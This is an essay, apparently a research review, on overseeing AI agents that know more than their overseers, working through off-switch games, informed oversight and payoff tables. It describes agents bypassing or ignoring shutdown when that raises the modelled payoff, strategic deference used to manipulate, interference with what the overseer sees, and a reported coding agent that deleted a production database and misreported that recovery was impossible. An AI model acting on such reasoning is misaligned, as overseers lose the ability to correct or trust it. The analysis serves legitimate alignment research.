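# Overseeing an AI that knows more about its environment than its overseer does

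## The problem: an overseer who sees less than the agent

An AI agent is a system that acts in some environment, such as a company's software or a warehouse, and may report on what it finds there. Its overseer is the person or system that judges, approves, corrects or shuts down the agent. Because the agent gathers information as it works, it has often seen things that the overseer has not when she has to make a decision. This gap complicates two aims of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One is scalable oversight, which means methods that let a weaker or less informed overseer supervise a stronger or better informed AI. The other is corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating its overseer. Neither helps the overseer much if she lacks the facts she needs to make her decision.

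*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a typical case. A chief executive with no technical training supervises an AI coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login module so that the module can handle other requests while it waits for slow operations to finish. While reading the codebase, the agent has found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations run in the wrong order. The rewrite will expose this fault, and under heavy traffic some users will be unable to log in.

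The executive can read the proposal, and she knows better than the agent whether she would trade some reliability for speed. Once the change is live, she can track the rate of failed logins and the number of complaints. But when she has to approve or reject the rewrite, she cannot tell it from a harmless one, because the race condition is the agent's private information, meaning something one party has observed and the other has not.

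### Missing facts and missing skill

The executive has not seen the faulty code, so she faces an information gap, meaning that she lacks facts the agent has. She also faces a capability gap, meaning that she could not evaluate those facts if she had them. She would not recognise the fault even if the agent showed her the faulty lines. A senior engineer who had never opened this codebase would face only the information gap, and showing him those lines would close it.

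Definitions of scalable oversight tend not to separate an overseer's lack of information from a lack of skill. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on scarce attention, describing the problem as using limited amounts of human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Researchers who run experiments tend to emphasize skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which studies AI systems arguing before a judge, recommends that the gap between judge and AI come from several capabilities, not from information alone, because superhuman systems will probably differ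 from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in factual knowledge.

An overseer can know less than an AI even when the AI has no superhuman skill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One researcher's remark is weak evidence, but their analysis of leading open-source AI projects also found fewer human review comments per line as output grew. Reviewers could presumably understand much of the code if they read it, but they are short of time, which limits what they know when they approve a change just as a lack of skill would.

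*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four conditions for a corrigible agent, some of which directly concern what its programmers know. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least tells the programmers about them. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

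Later work often defines corrigibility more narrowly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside non-deception and the repair of safety measures to focus on how agents respond to shutdown requests, and *Corrigibility Transformation* defines corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels. Narrow definitions are easier to formalise, but they can leave out what matters most to an overseer who sees less than the agent. For example, a coding agent could obey every request to stop but not tell her about a fault that would have led her to make one.

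### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives the best-known formal argument that an AI would want to leave its off switch alone. The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one action the robot might take, whose value to the human is *U*. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human (disabling the switch is one way to do this). It can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

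The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so both players want exactly the same outcomes. This is called the common payoff assumption. But the robot is unsure what *U* is. The human cannot write her preferences down as a formula, but when she faces this particular action, she knows whether it is good for her. If she is rational, she allows it only when *U* is above zero.

Suppose the action is worth +4 or −6 with equal odds. If the robot acts blindly, the expected value is half of 4 minus half of 6, or −1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, the human lets the +4 action through and blocks the −6 action, so the expected value is half of 4 plus half of 0, which is 2. Waiting wins. In general the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

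Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value given what the robot believes. The first term is the average after the human has removed the bad cases. The second is the best the robot can do by going on the average alone. The difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that both a good and a bad outcome are possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's finger on the switch is a source of information about *U*.

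All of this depends on the human using the switch well. If the robot is certain of *U*, it has no reason to defer to someone who might make the wrong decision. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The toddler lacks the ability to decide well, but the model does not vary how much the human can see. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges in a footnote that the human and robot may have different information about the world, but the danger it describes is that the robot lacks a key fact the human has.

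### When the agent is the one who knows

The action is again worth +4 or −6 with equal odds, but now only the agent can see which. If the agent waits for the human to decide, she knows only the odds. Approving is worth −1 on average, so she switches the agent off and gets 0. If the agent decides alone, it acts when the value is +4 and switches itself off when the value is −6, so the expected value is 2.

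| Who sees the value | Who decides | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Agent acts blindly | −1 |
| Human | Human | 2 |
| Agent | Human, on the odds | 0 |
| Agent | Agent | 2 |

The 2017 argument for deferring has become an argument against it, although neither player's goals have changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in effect already explained why, by considering a human whose choice has no connection with *U*. They showed that waiting for such a human is never better than the better of acting immediately and switching itself off. The same applies to an overseer who decides on the odds, because she makes the same choice whether the action is good or bad. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) later proved the general result that a party who already has all the relevant information the other has can make the decision alone.

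In this example the uninformed overseer is too cautious and misses out on a good action. She can also be too trusting. Tong assigns +430 to a harmless proposal and −840 to a harmful one, with a 30% chance of harm. The average value of approving is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49, so an executive who decides by this average approves the login rewrite, even though the agent knows it is harmful.

Economists have long studied this situation as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent whose actions or qualities she cannot fully observe. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies this framework to AI and stresses that an information gap can lead an agent to act against the principal's wishes even when their incentives are identical. Giving an agent the right goals is therefore not enough to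 ensure that it does what the principal wants.

In practice, neither side knows everything. The executive knows how much a failed login matters to her, and the agent knows how likely one is. The value of the rewrite depends on both, so neither can work it out alone. If she hands over the decision, the agent may get her priorities wrong, but if she keeps it, she decides without knowing about the bug. They have to share some information, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when they do.

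### The same gap in training

The off-switch game assumes an agent that already has the right goal. Developers first have to produce such an agent, often by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to produce whatever earns a high reward. Somebody has to set those rewards, which is difficult when the agent knows things its overseer doesn't. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, called this problem "informed oversight".

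*Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, describes an agent A that produces an output *y* and an overseer B that rewards it. B wants the reward, B(*y*), to track *U*(*y*), the output's true value. Training A on this reward amounts to training it on true value only if B's estimate is efficient relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict the estimate's errors. If A can predict them, the reward gives it an incentive to exploit them.

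The entry's main example is meant to show that a smarter overseer is not enough. The agent, A, solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in part of the grid, which is valuable only if it belongs to some complete solution. The overseer, B, is better at Sudoku and can find solutions of her own, but most of them will not match A's fragment, and she has no easy way to tell whether it fits some other solution. A had a thought while solving the puzzle that B never had, so B lacks information that A has, even though she is more capable.

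Here A can simply show B the full grid to check, but other tasks do not allow that. Suppose B wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in the pixels. Someone who knows how a message was hidden can prove that it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean, so B has to give clean and doctored pictures the same score. According to a comment on the Arbital entry, the hard part is getting the agent that produced an output to give the arguments *against* it. The login rewrite looks more like the cat pictures than the Sudoku. The agent could easily demonstrate the race condition to an engineer, but if it says nothing, the engineer can't distinguish it from an agent that found no fault.

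The entry mentions that B could instead look at A's thought processes as well as its output, but notes that B would then have to understand something about how A thinks. Access to everything A has seen would also not be enough if B could not make sense of it.

### Two arguments about relying on the agent

The table shows why honest reports from the agent matter. An overseer who hears the true value before she decides gets 2, the same as if the agent had decided alone, and she still holds the switch. Without a report, she must either settle for 0 or give up control. She could in principle inspect the codebase herself, but doing so every time would leave little point in having the agent. On this view, a reporting channel, meaning any means by which the agent tells the overseer what it has observed or done, lets her oversee the agent while keeping it useful.

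Relying on the agent's reports is riskier when the agent and the overseer don't share a payoff. Suppose the agent wants the action to go ahead whatever it is worth to her, so it reports +4 every time. If she believes it, she gets −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 she would get by ignoring it. If she thinks the agent is honest with probability *p* and otherwise of this kind, trusting its reports is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. That beats ignoring them only if *p* is above one third. The threshold rises with the size of the possible loss. If the bad outcome were −60 instead of −6, she would need to be more than 93% sure that the agent is honest.

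This can happen without the agent sending any message. An agent that shares her goals could switch itself off whenever the action is bad and wait for her whenever it is good. She would learn to approve whenever it waits, and would get 2. An agent that simply wants the action to happen could then wait every time and get her approval. Both agents practise strategic deference, which means deferring because of what that will lead the overseer to believe or do. The second agent's deference amounts to manipulation, which means influencing her decision by shaping her beliefs in ways she would reject if she understood them.

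Penalties for lying may not help much. Soares and colleagues argued that an agent with the wrong goals would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, and that a penalty would only push it to look for ways of changing their beliefs that the penalty doesn't define as deception. They also showed, in a simple model, that an agent that places too little value on being shut down will accept a loss to make its programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, for instance by deceiving them, while one that values shutdown too highly will accept a loss to get the button pressed. These results concern idealised agents that maximise a fixed utility function, and how far they carry over to trained models is an empirical question.

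The first argument would be supported if overseers made better decisions, by their own preferences, with the agent's reports than without them, including when the agent could gain by slanting them. It would also be supported if agents volunteered facts that count against their own proposals. The second would be supported if overseers did worse with the reports than they would have done by ignoring them, or if agents were candid only about what the overseer can check. Selective deferring proves little by itself, since an agent with the right goals also defers selectively.

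A false report can also be hard to interpret. In 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted data from user Jason Lemkin's production database, then told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. These faults need different treatment, and Lemkin could not tell from the false statement which one the agent had.

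## When an AI that shares the human's goals should defer

If the agent wants exactly what the overseer wants, any remaining trouble comes from the information gap between them. The question of who should decide is hardest when each knows something the other needs, as the chief executive and the coding agent do.

Garber and colleagues built a model of such cases, the partially observable off-switch game, and published it in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Partial observability means seeing only some of the facts on which the outcome depends. The game has three steps:

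1. Chance picks a state of the world, *S*. Both parties know how likely each state is.
2. The overseer and the agent each observe something about *S*. Their observations may overlap.
3. They make the same moves as in the 2017 off-switch game: the agent acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the overseer decides.

Both parties then receive the same payoff, *u*ₐ(*S*) if the action went ahead and *u*ₒ(*S*) if it did not. In the examples below, *u*ₒ is always 0. The 2017 game is the special case in which the agent knows nothing that the overseer doesn't.

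A policy is a complete plan for what a party will do after each thing it might observe. Garber and colleagues study the optimal policy pair, the combination of one policy for each party that gives the highest expected common payoff. If the agent bypasses the overseer in such a pair, it does so because no other pair would have given her a higher expected payoff, at least by the payoffs in the model.

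### The file deletion game

A user wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the agent knows which code it has. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code fails on version 2.0 without doing much harm.

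| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

She sees the row and the agent sees the column. Each cell has a probability of one quarter, and not running the code is worth 0.

If the agent always waits, a user on version 1.0 switches it off, because the code's payoff is either +3 or −5, which averages −1. A user on version 2.0 lets the code run, because the payoff is either −1 or +5, which averages 2. The expected payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the agent instead made every decision alone, it would run legacy code for an average payoff of 1 and gain nothing on average from modern code, so the expected payoff would be only 1/2.

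In the optimal pair, the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits when it has modern code, and the user decides as before. The payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. All of the improvement over always waiting comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth +3 and which the user would have blocked because she could not rule out a crash. The agent bypasses her switch half of the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals.

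If the agent tells her which code it has before she decides, she runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and blocks the other two combinations. The average payoff is then (3 + 5)/4, or 2.

| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Agent decides everything alone | 1/2 |
| Agent always waits and reports nothing | 1 |
| Agent runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 7/4 |
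| Agent reports the code type and the user always decides | 2 |

So the case for bypassing her depends on the agent being unable to tell her what it knows. Letting her control every decision loses 3/4 of a point without a report from the agent, but a report eliminates that loss.

### When one party can decide alone

Garber and colleagues call a party's observation redundant if it adds nothing about the state of the world, *S*, to what the other party has seen. The agent's observation is redundant if it is statistically independent of *S* given the overseer's observation. For example, if the agent has read a summary of a server log and the overseer has read the whole log, the agent's observation is redundant. Even if the log is incomplete, the summary cannot tell her anything more about the server.

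If the agent's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always waits. If the overseer's observation is redundant, there is one in which the agent never waits. If the less informed party had an exact copy of what the other has seen, the better informed party could still make every decision alone, because it would know everything that either of them knew. Taking the copy away cannot improve their best result, and it doesn't change what the better informed party can achieve alone, so deciding alone is still optimal.

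The result shows that waiting for a better informed overseer does not lower the agent's payoff. But the agent need not prefer waiting, because if it is sure she would approve, it gets the same payoff whether it waits or acts.

The result extends to a second version of the game, in which each party sends one message after making its observation and before anyone acts. The messages are cheap talk, which means that sending them doesn't directly affect the payoff and nobody can check them. An agent with at least as many possible messages as possible observations can report everything it has seen. This makes its knowledge redundant, so there is an optimal pair in which it always waits. Two messages are enough in the file deletion game.

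If the user instead tells the agent which version she has, the agent can decide alone, never wait, and also earn 2. Both arrangements have the same payoff, so if there are other reasons for the overseer to keep the final say, she can do so without lowering the payoff, provided that the agent can report everything relevant. Full reporting is easy with two kinds of code. But an agent that has read an entire codebase has far more possible observations than a busy executive could absorb, so the cases between full reporting and none matter more in practice.

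### Why the agent may ask a better informed overseer less often

Garber and colleagues show that an agent should not always defer more when the overseer has more information or the agent has less.

The counterexample adds a third version to the file deletion game. The user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The agent has code A, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or code B, which works on 1.1 and 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely.

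| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 1, running the code has a negative expected value whichever type the agent holds (−1/2 for A and −1 for B), so she blocks it. If it is a 2, she approves. The agent does best by waiting for her decision with both types, so the code runs only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6, or 1.

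When she can see the full version number, in the optimal pair she blocks on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. For code B, this blocks only the crash worth −5, so the agent waits. For code A, she would block the +1 and approve the −2 on the older versions, so the agent runs it without asking. The payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or 4/3, while the agent waits half as often as before.

Garber and colleagues explain this by which sets of cases the two parties can single out together. With only the first digit, no pair of plans can run the code in every case except the one worth −5. With the full number, a pair can, but only if the agent stops waiting with code A. New information lets the two parties single out new sets of cases, and the best of these may require the agent to wait more or less.

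The same table can also show what a report of the code type would add.

| The user sees | Agent always waits, no report | Optimal pair, no report | Agent reports, user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full version number | 7/6 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

The better informed user gains even if the agent always waits (7/6 instead of 1), so informing her helps without anyone giving up the switch. The agent's report adds nothing for the user who sees one digit, since she would block either type of code on the older versions. For the user who sees the full number, it adds 1/3 to the best payoff they can get without it. Informing the overseer and getting reports from the agent are therefore complements in this example.

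In all these games, better information for either party never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which depends on a careful definition of "less information". Suppose there are two digits, each 1 or 2, and the action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If each party sees one digit, their best average payoff is 3/4. If the agent sees nothing and the overseer learns only whether the digits differ, they get 1, although together they know less, because the overseer makes the decision and now has the one fact that matters. The theorem therefore counts a change as a loss of information only if it makes each party's observations less precise separately, without revealing anything about what the other has seen.

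#### A less informed agent

Limiting what an agent sees may also fail to make it depend more on people. In another example, an agent can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's codebase, but it sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the agent sees how many bugs there are. The six combinations of skill level and bug count are again equally likely.

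| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An agent that can tell all three levels apart acts alone when there are many bugs, because the attempt is then good for everyone. Otherwise it waits for the human's decision, and a novice approves and an expert refuses. This policy captures every positive payoff and no negative one, for a total of 11/6.

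Now suppose the agent cannot distinguish "some" bugs from "many". It still waits when there are few, but otherwise it acts without asking. If it also waited in those other cases, an expert would refuse every time, and the pair would lose the +2 to avoid the −1. Restricting the agent's view therefore lowers the pair's payoff to 5/3 and makes the agent defer less often.

#### A few more messages

A channel too narrow for a full report can have a stronger effect. Garber and colleagues construct a family of games in which the agent sees one of two rare things, each with probability *p*, or a common thing the rest of the time. The overseer sees one of four equally likely things. Each payoff in the table below is already multiplied by the probability of the agent's observation, so the expected payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

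| The overseer sees | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the agent cannot send any information, it does best by always waiting. The overseer then approves only when she sees B4, and the payoff is 30/4. Acting alone in the common case would lower the payoff to 29/4.

If the agent can instead choose between two messages, it can tell her which rare case it has seen, and she can then approve in B1 or B2 as appropriate, as well as in B4. Each rare case now contributes 15. No message is left for the common case, so the agent acts there without waiting, which contributes 9. The total is 39/4, and the agent waits only with probability 2*p*. If each rare case has a 1% chance, the agent now waits 2% of the time instead of every time. A third message would let it report everything,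 and it could then go back to waiting every time for a payoff of 41/4.

The printed numbers contain a small error. With two messages, the agent could also earn 39/4 by waiting every time and using the same message for one rare case and the common one. Raising the +1 in the table to +1.5 breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the general result stands.

Limiting what the overseer can tell the agent does not reliably make the agent wait more often either. In another constructed game, the agent has five possible observations. When the overseer can send it nothing, it waits after only one of them. When she can answer one yes-or-no question, it waits after two of them whichever answer she gives, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.3.

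All of these are existence proofs. They refute the claim that more information for the overseer, or a wider channel from the agent, *must* make the agent defer more, but they don't show that it usually defers less. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such payoffs arise naturally. A developer could still reasonably expect informing an overseer to help, but would have to check whether the agent also bypasses her more often.

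### Deferring as a signal

In the optimal pair for the file deletion game, the agent waits only when it has modern code, so a user who knows its policy can tell from the request which code it has. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication, and it carries at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The bit doesn't affect the user's decisions in that game. She would block on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0 whether or not she thought about why the agent was asking. The same is true of the three-version game and the bug-fixing game. So the odd effects of information on waiting cannot all come from the overseer reading signals. They also arise because the agent anticipates her decisions and doesn't ask her about cases in which she would choose badly.

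To separate the two causes, Garber and colleagues model an overseer who ignores the signal in the agent's request and decides only on her own observation. For her, better information can be harmful. In the next game, she sees the row, the agent sees the column, and all six cells are equally likely.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

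Suppose at first that she can recognise row 3 but cannot tell rows 1 and 2 apart. Those two rows average +1/4, so she approves in both. The agent therefore waits in column A and switches itself off in column B, which prevents the −3. The payoff is (1 + 2)/6, or 1/2.

Then she learns to tell rows 1 and 2 apart. Row 2 averages −1/2, so she starts blocking it, although that average includes a −3 that the agent would never have let through. She now approves only in row 1, and the agent's best reply is to wait every time, for a payoff of 1/3. Both are worse off than before she learned the difference, even though the agent now defers more.

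An equally well informed overseer who understood the signal would keep the payoff at 1/2. She would infer that the agent asks only in column A, where row 2 is worth +2, and would approve. If the agent simply reported the column, she could also approve row 1 in column B, and the payoff would be 2/3. The report does better because she receives it in both columns, whereas the silent signal works only if the agent gives up on column B.

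There are reasons to take seriously the case of an overseer who ignores signals. Garber and colleagues point to experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand thought only one or two steps ahead about what the other player would do. They also prove that finding an optimal policy pair is computationally hard in general, since deciding whether a pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete. The plan of an overseer who ignores the signal, however, is easy to compute. An agent facing such an overseer could gain by keeping her less informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees, even when she plays optimally.

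Asking the overseer may not be worthwhile if she won't take the question as a warning. In Tong's version of the login example, asking carries a 100-point penalty, and an executive who infers nothing from the question approves the rewrite anyway, so the agent goes ahead without asking. If she instead takes the question to mean that something is wrong, she stops the rewrite. Repetition can help her learn what the question means, because she sees the outcomes and when the agent chose to ask.

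The signal also disappears if the agent needs approval for every change. Every request then looks the same, so the overseer learns nothing from being asked. She has to rely on the agent's reports or her own inspection for whatever she needs to know.

### What happens when asking is costly or answers are unreliable

Garber and colleagues assume that asking for feedback doesn't lower the payoff, that the game lasts one round and that the overseer is rational. The best policy in the file deletion game depends on the first assumption. Suppose each request lowers both parties' payoff by *c*. If the agent reports the code type and always waits, the payoff is 2 − *c*. If it runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, it asks half as often and the payoff is 7/4 − *c*/2. Full deference is better only if *c* is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 5/2, the agent should run legacy code without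 asking, even though it could report perfectly, and above 5/2 it should not ask at all.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, test the same three assumptions in the original off-switch game. That game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an AI learns what a person wants by interacting with her. They first let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The AI proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The AI concludes that this action is bad, but 99 rounds remain in which it could do something useful. Its best way to help her is to disobey the order and stay on, do nothing for one round, and then propose the other action.

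Letting the human also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown, fixes this. The agent can then infer from a shutdown order that nothing else it could do is worthwhile either, so it no longer has a reason to stay on. But this works only if she judges correctly, and a plan that stretches over many rounds is hard to judge. An agent that knows she wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time may sometimes do better by ignoring her.

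Freedman and Gleave suggest that the agent ask the human only about small steps, which she can judge more reliably. Longer tasks then require more requests. In their example, a household robot asks before it picks up each mug. Once the agent has to account for the time she spends answering, its best policy is to skip the question whenever it is fairly sure of the answer. They doubt that skipping questions should count as a failure, since the robot would still shut down if she told it to.

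The agent also has to understand the human's answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so an error rate above about 1.2% makes booking without asking the better choice. Neth also argues that an agent need not value information at all. One that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because it might be misleading.

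Most of these complications give a helpful agent more reasons to act without asking. They do little to weaken the main result of Garber and colleagues, which already holds under conditions that favour deference. They do weaken the reassuring result that constant deference loses nothing when the agent reports fully, because somebody has to read the reports and answer the requests. Applying the results to longer tasks is also not straightforward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many states, but its agent asks because of rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

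### Why avoiding shutdown can matter even when it raises the payoff

Garber and colleagues give two reasons to object to an AI bypassing the switch even when doing so gives the overseer the best possible payoff. First, it is useful to know when an agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, people's preferences can be too complicated for a payoff function to express, so a policy that maximises the payoff in the model may still serve the overseer badly.

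The second answer is stronger, as changing one number in the file deletion game shows. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 is worth −10 to the user because the failed run damages something she cares about, but the agent still values it at −1. The agent keeps running legacy code without asking, so the true payoff of the supposedly optimal pair is (3 − 10 + 5)/4, or −1/2. If the agent always waited and reported nothing, she would block everything and get 0. If it reported the code type and let her decide, she would still get 2, because she would never run legacy code on version 2.0. The agent has no reason to misreport in this case, because it also gives that combination a negative value. If an error made it give the combination a positive value, it could have a reason to misreport, and the two would no longer share a goal in the relevant sense.

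The 7/4 result depends on the agent having the right value for every case it handles alone, while the result of 2 can hold even if some of those values are wrong, because the person who knows what she wants makes each decision once she has the facts.

A designer could also prevent the agent from trading deference for payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The goals are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on a higher goal, provided the task payoff has fixed upper and lower limits. Such an agent waits regardless of what it or the human knows, so the effects that Garber and colleagues found cannot arise.

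This guarantees deference but not good decisions. In the file deletion game without messages, it reduces the payoff from 7/4 to 1. Nayebi proves that the human will on average be no worse off than with the agent switched off, which is a weak guarantee when she could have had 7/4. The proof assumes that she reliably shuts the agent down whenever she expects the action to do harm, and that shutdown itself is not harmful.

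If the same agent can send messages, it can reach 2 while waiting every time. It volunteers the code type only because this helps with the task, the last goal on its list. Its truthfulness goal would not ensure that it shares this information, because it could satisfy that goal by saying nothing.

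## How an AI with the same goals passes on what it knows

An agent that shares the overseer's goals wants her to know whatever would improve her decision, and it can tell her if it can send messages that she will read and understand. But sometimes it controls only whether to ask for her decision and what appears on her screen. A request can warn her, but only if she recognizes it as a warning. Changing what she sees can point her towards the right choice, but it may also remove information she could have used.

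### Choosing whether to ask and whether to look

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, describes a simple interface for asking. At each step, a pretrained model proposes an action, and the agent chooses either to go ahead with it ("play") or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
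| Agent plays | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposal goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can change the outcome only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati give her no way to override an agent that acts without asking, because they are modelling settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. Safety therefore depends on the agent's willingness to ask. The human and the agent choose at the same time because a person can't watch every decision and in practice decides in advance how much attention to pay.

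In the main version of the game, both players lose points for every unsafe action, question and intervention. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in a given situation, the human is no worse off. When both players have the same payoff, these conditions always hold and the result is nearly trivial.

They also tested whether two players could learn to use the interface. In a grid world with patches of lava, the simulated human could recognise a deadly move but could only replace it with a random safe one. The pair still learned to avoid the lava completely while intervening on about 28% of steps. In a second test, they trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations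 and 3.9% of safe ones.

So two players can learn from a shared reward to judge when oversight is worthwhile. But neither player in these tests had private information, so the tests don't show that an agent can communicate a fact to an overseer who doesn't know it.

### The warehouse robot

Tong adds private information to the same interface. A robot arm in a warehouse proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors have detected a partly collapsed shelf bracket, so the grasp will bring the stack down. The operator, who has no background in robotics, cannot read the sensors from the floor. She knows how much each outcome matters to her, and the robot knows how likely each one is.

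| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 0% | 80% |

If the bracket is damaged, the grasp is worth 0.7 × (−1,000) + 0.2 × (−700) = −840. If the bracket is sound, the grasp is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so for her the grasp is worth 0.3 × (−840) + 0.7 × 430 = +49 on average, the same as in the executive and login rewrite examples. She therefore lets the robot proceed.

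Asking also loses the same 100 points, so if the operator would infer nothing from a request, the robot doesn't make one, and the stack probably falls. Overman and Bayati's guarantee still holds, because once the operator has decided to trust the robot, both are better off if it doesn't ask. But the problem is her decision to trust the robot, which the guarantee takes as given.

Now suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, she therefore knows that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. They lose 100 instead of 840. Since this happens 30% of the time, the average gain for this operator is 0.3 × 740, or 222.

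Tong gets a smaller figure because the robot isn't sure what the operator wants. It thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want the grasp to go ahead even with a damaged bracket, in which case the question only wastes 100 points. The average gain is then 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96.

#### The region of avoidable harm

Two probabilities determine whether the robot and the operator can avoid the harm. One is *q*, the probability the operator assigns to a hazard before the robot acts. The other is *b*, the robot's estimate of the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp.

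An operator who ignores the meaning of a request will stop the grasp only if *q* is above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%. Even if she understands the request perfectly, asking is worthwhile only if *b* is above 100/840, or about 12%. Avoidable harm therefore happens when *b* is above 12% and *q* is no more than 34%. The operator in the example, at 30%, is just below the 34% limit. If she treats a request as a warning, *q* no longer matters and the avoidable harm no longer happens.

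With *b* still at 50%, the average loss in the region is *q* × 320 points per grasp, which is 32 when *q* is 10% and about 106 when *q* is 33%. When *q* is 35%, the loss is zero, because the operator is now worried enough to stop the robot whenever it asks. An operator can therefore do better with a robot she trusts slightly less.

A warning is also less useful if the robot gives it too often. Suppose the robot asks before every hazardous grasp and before a fraction *f* of the safe ones, and the operator stops the grasp each time. The gain falls from 96 to 96 − 220.5*f*, which reaches zero when *f* is about 44%. If the robot asks before every grasp, she learns nothing from its requests, so she goes back to approving, and each question loses them 100 points.

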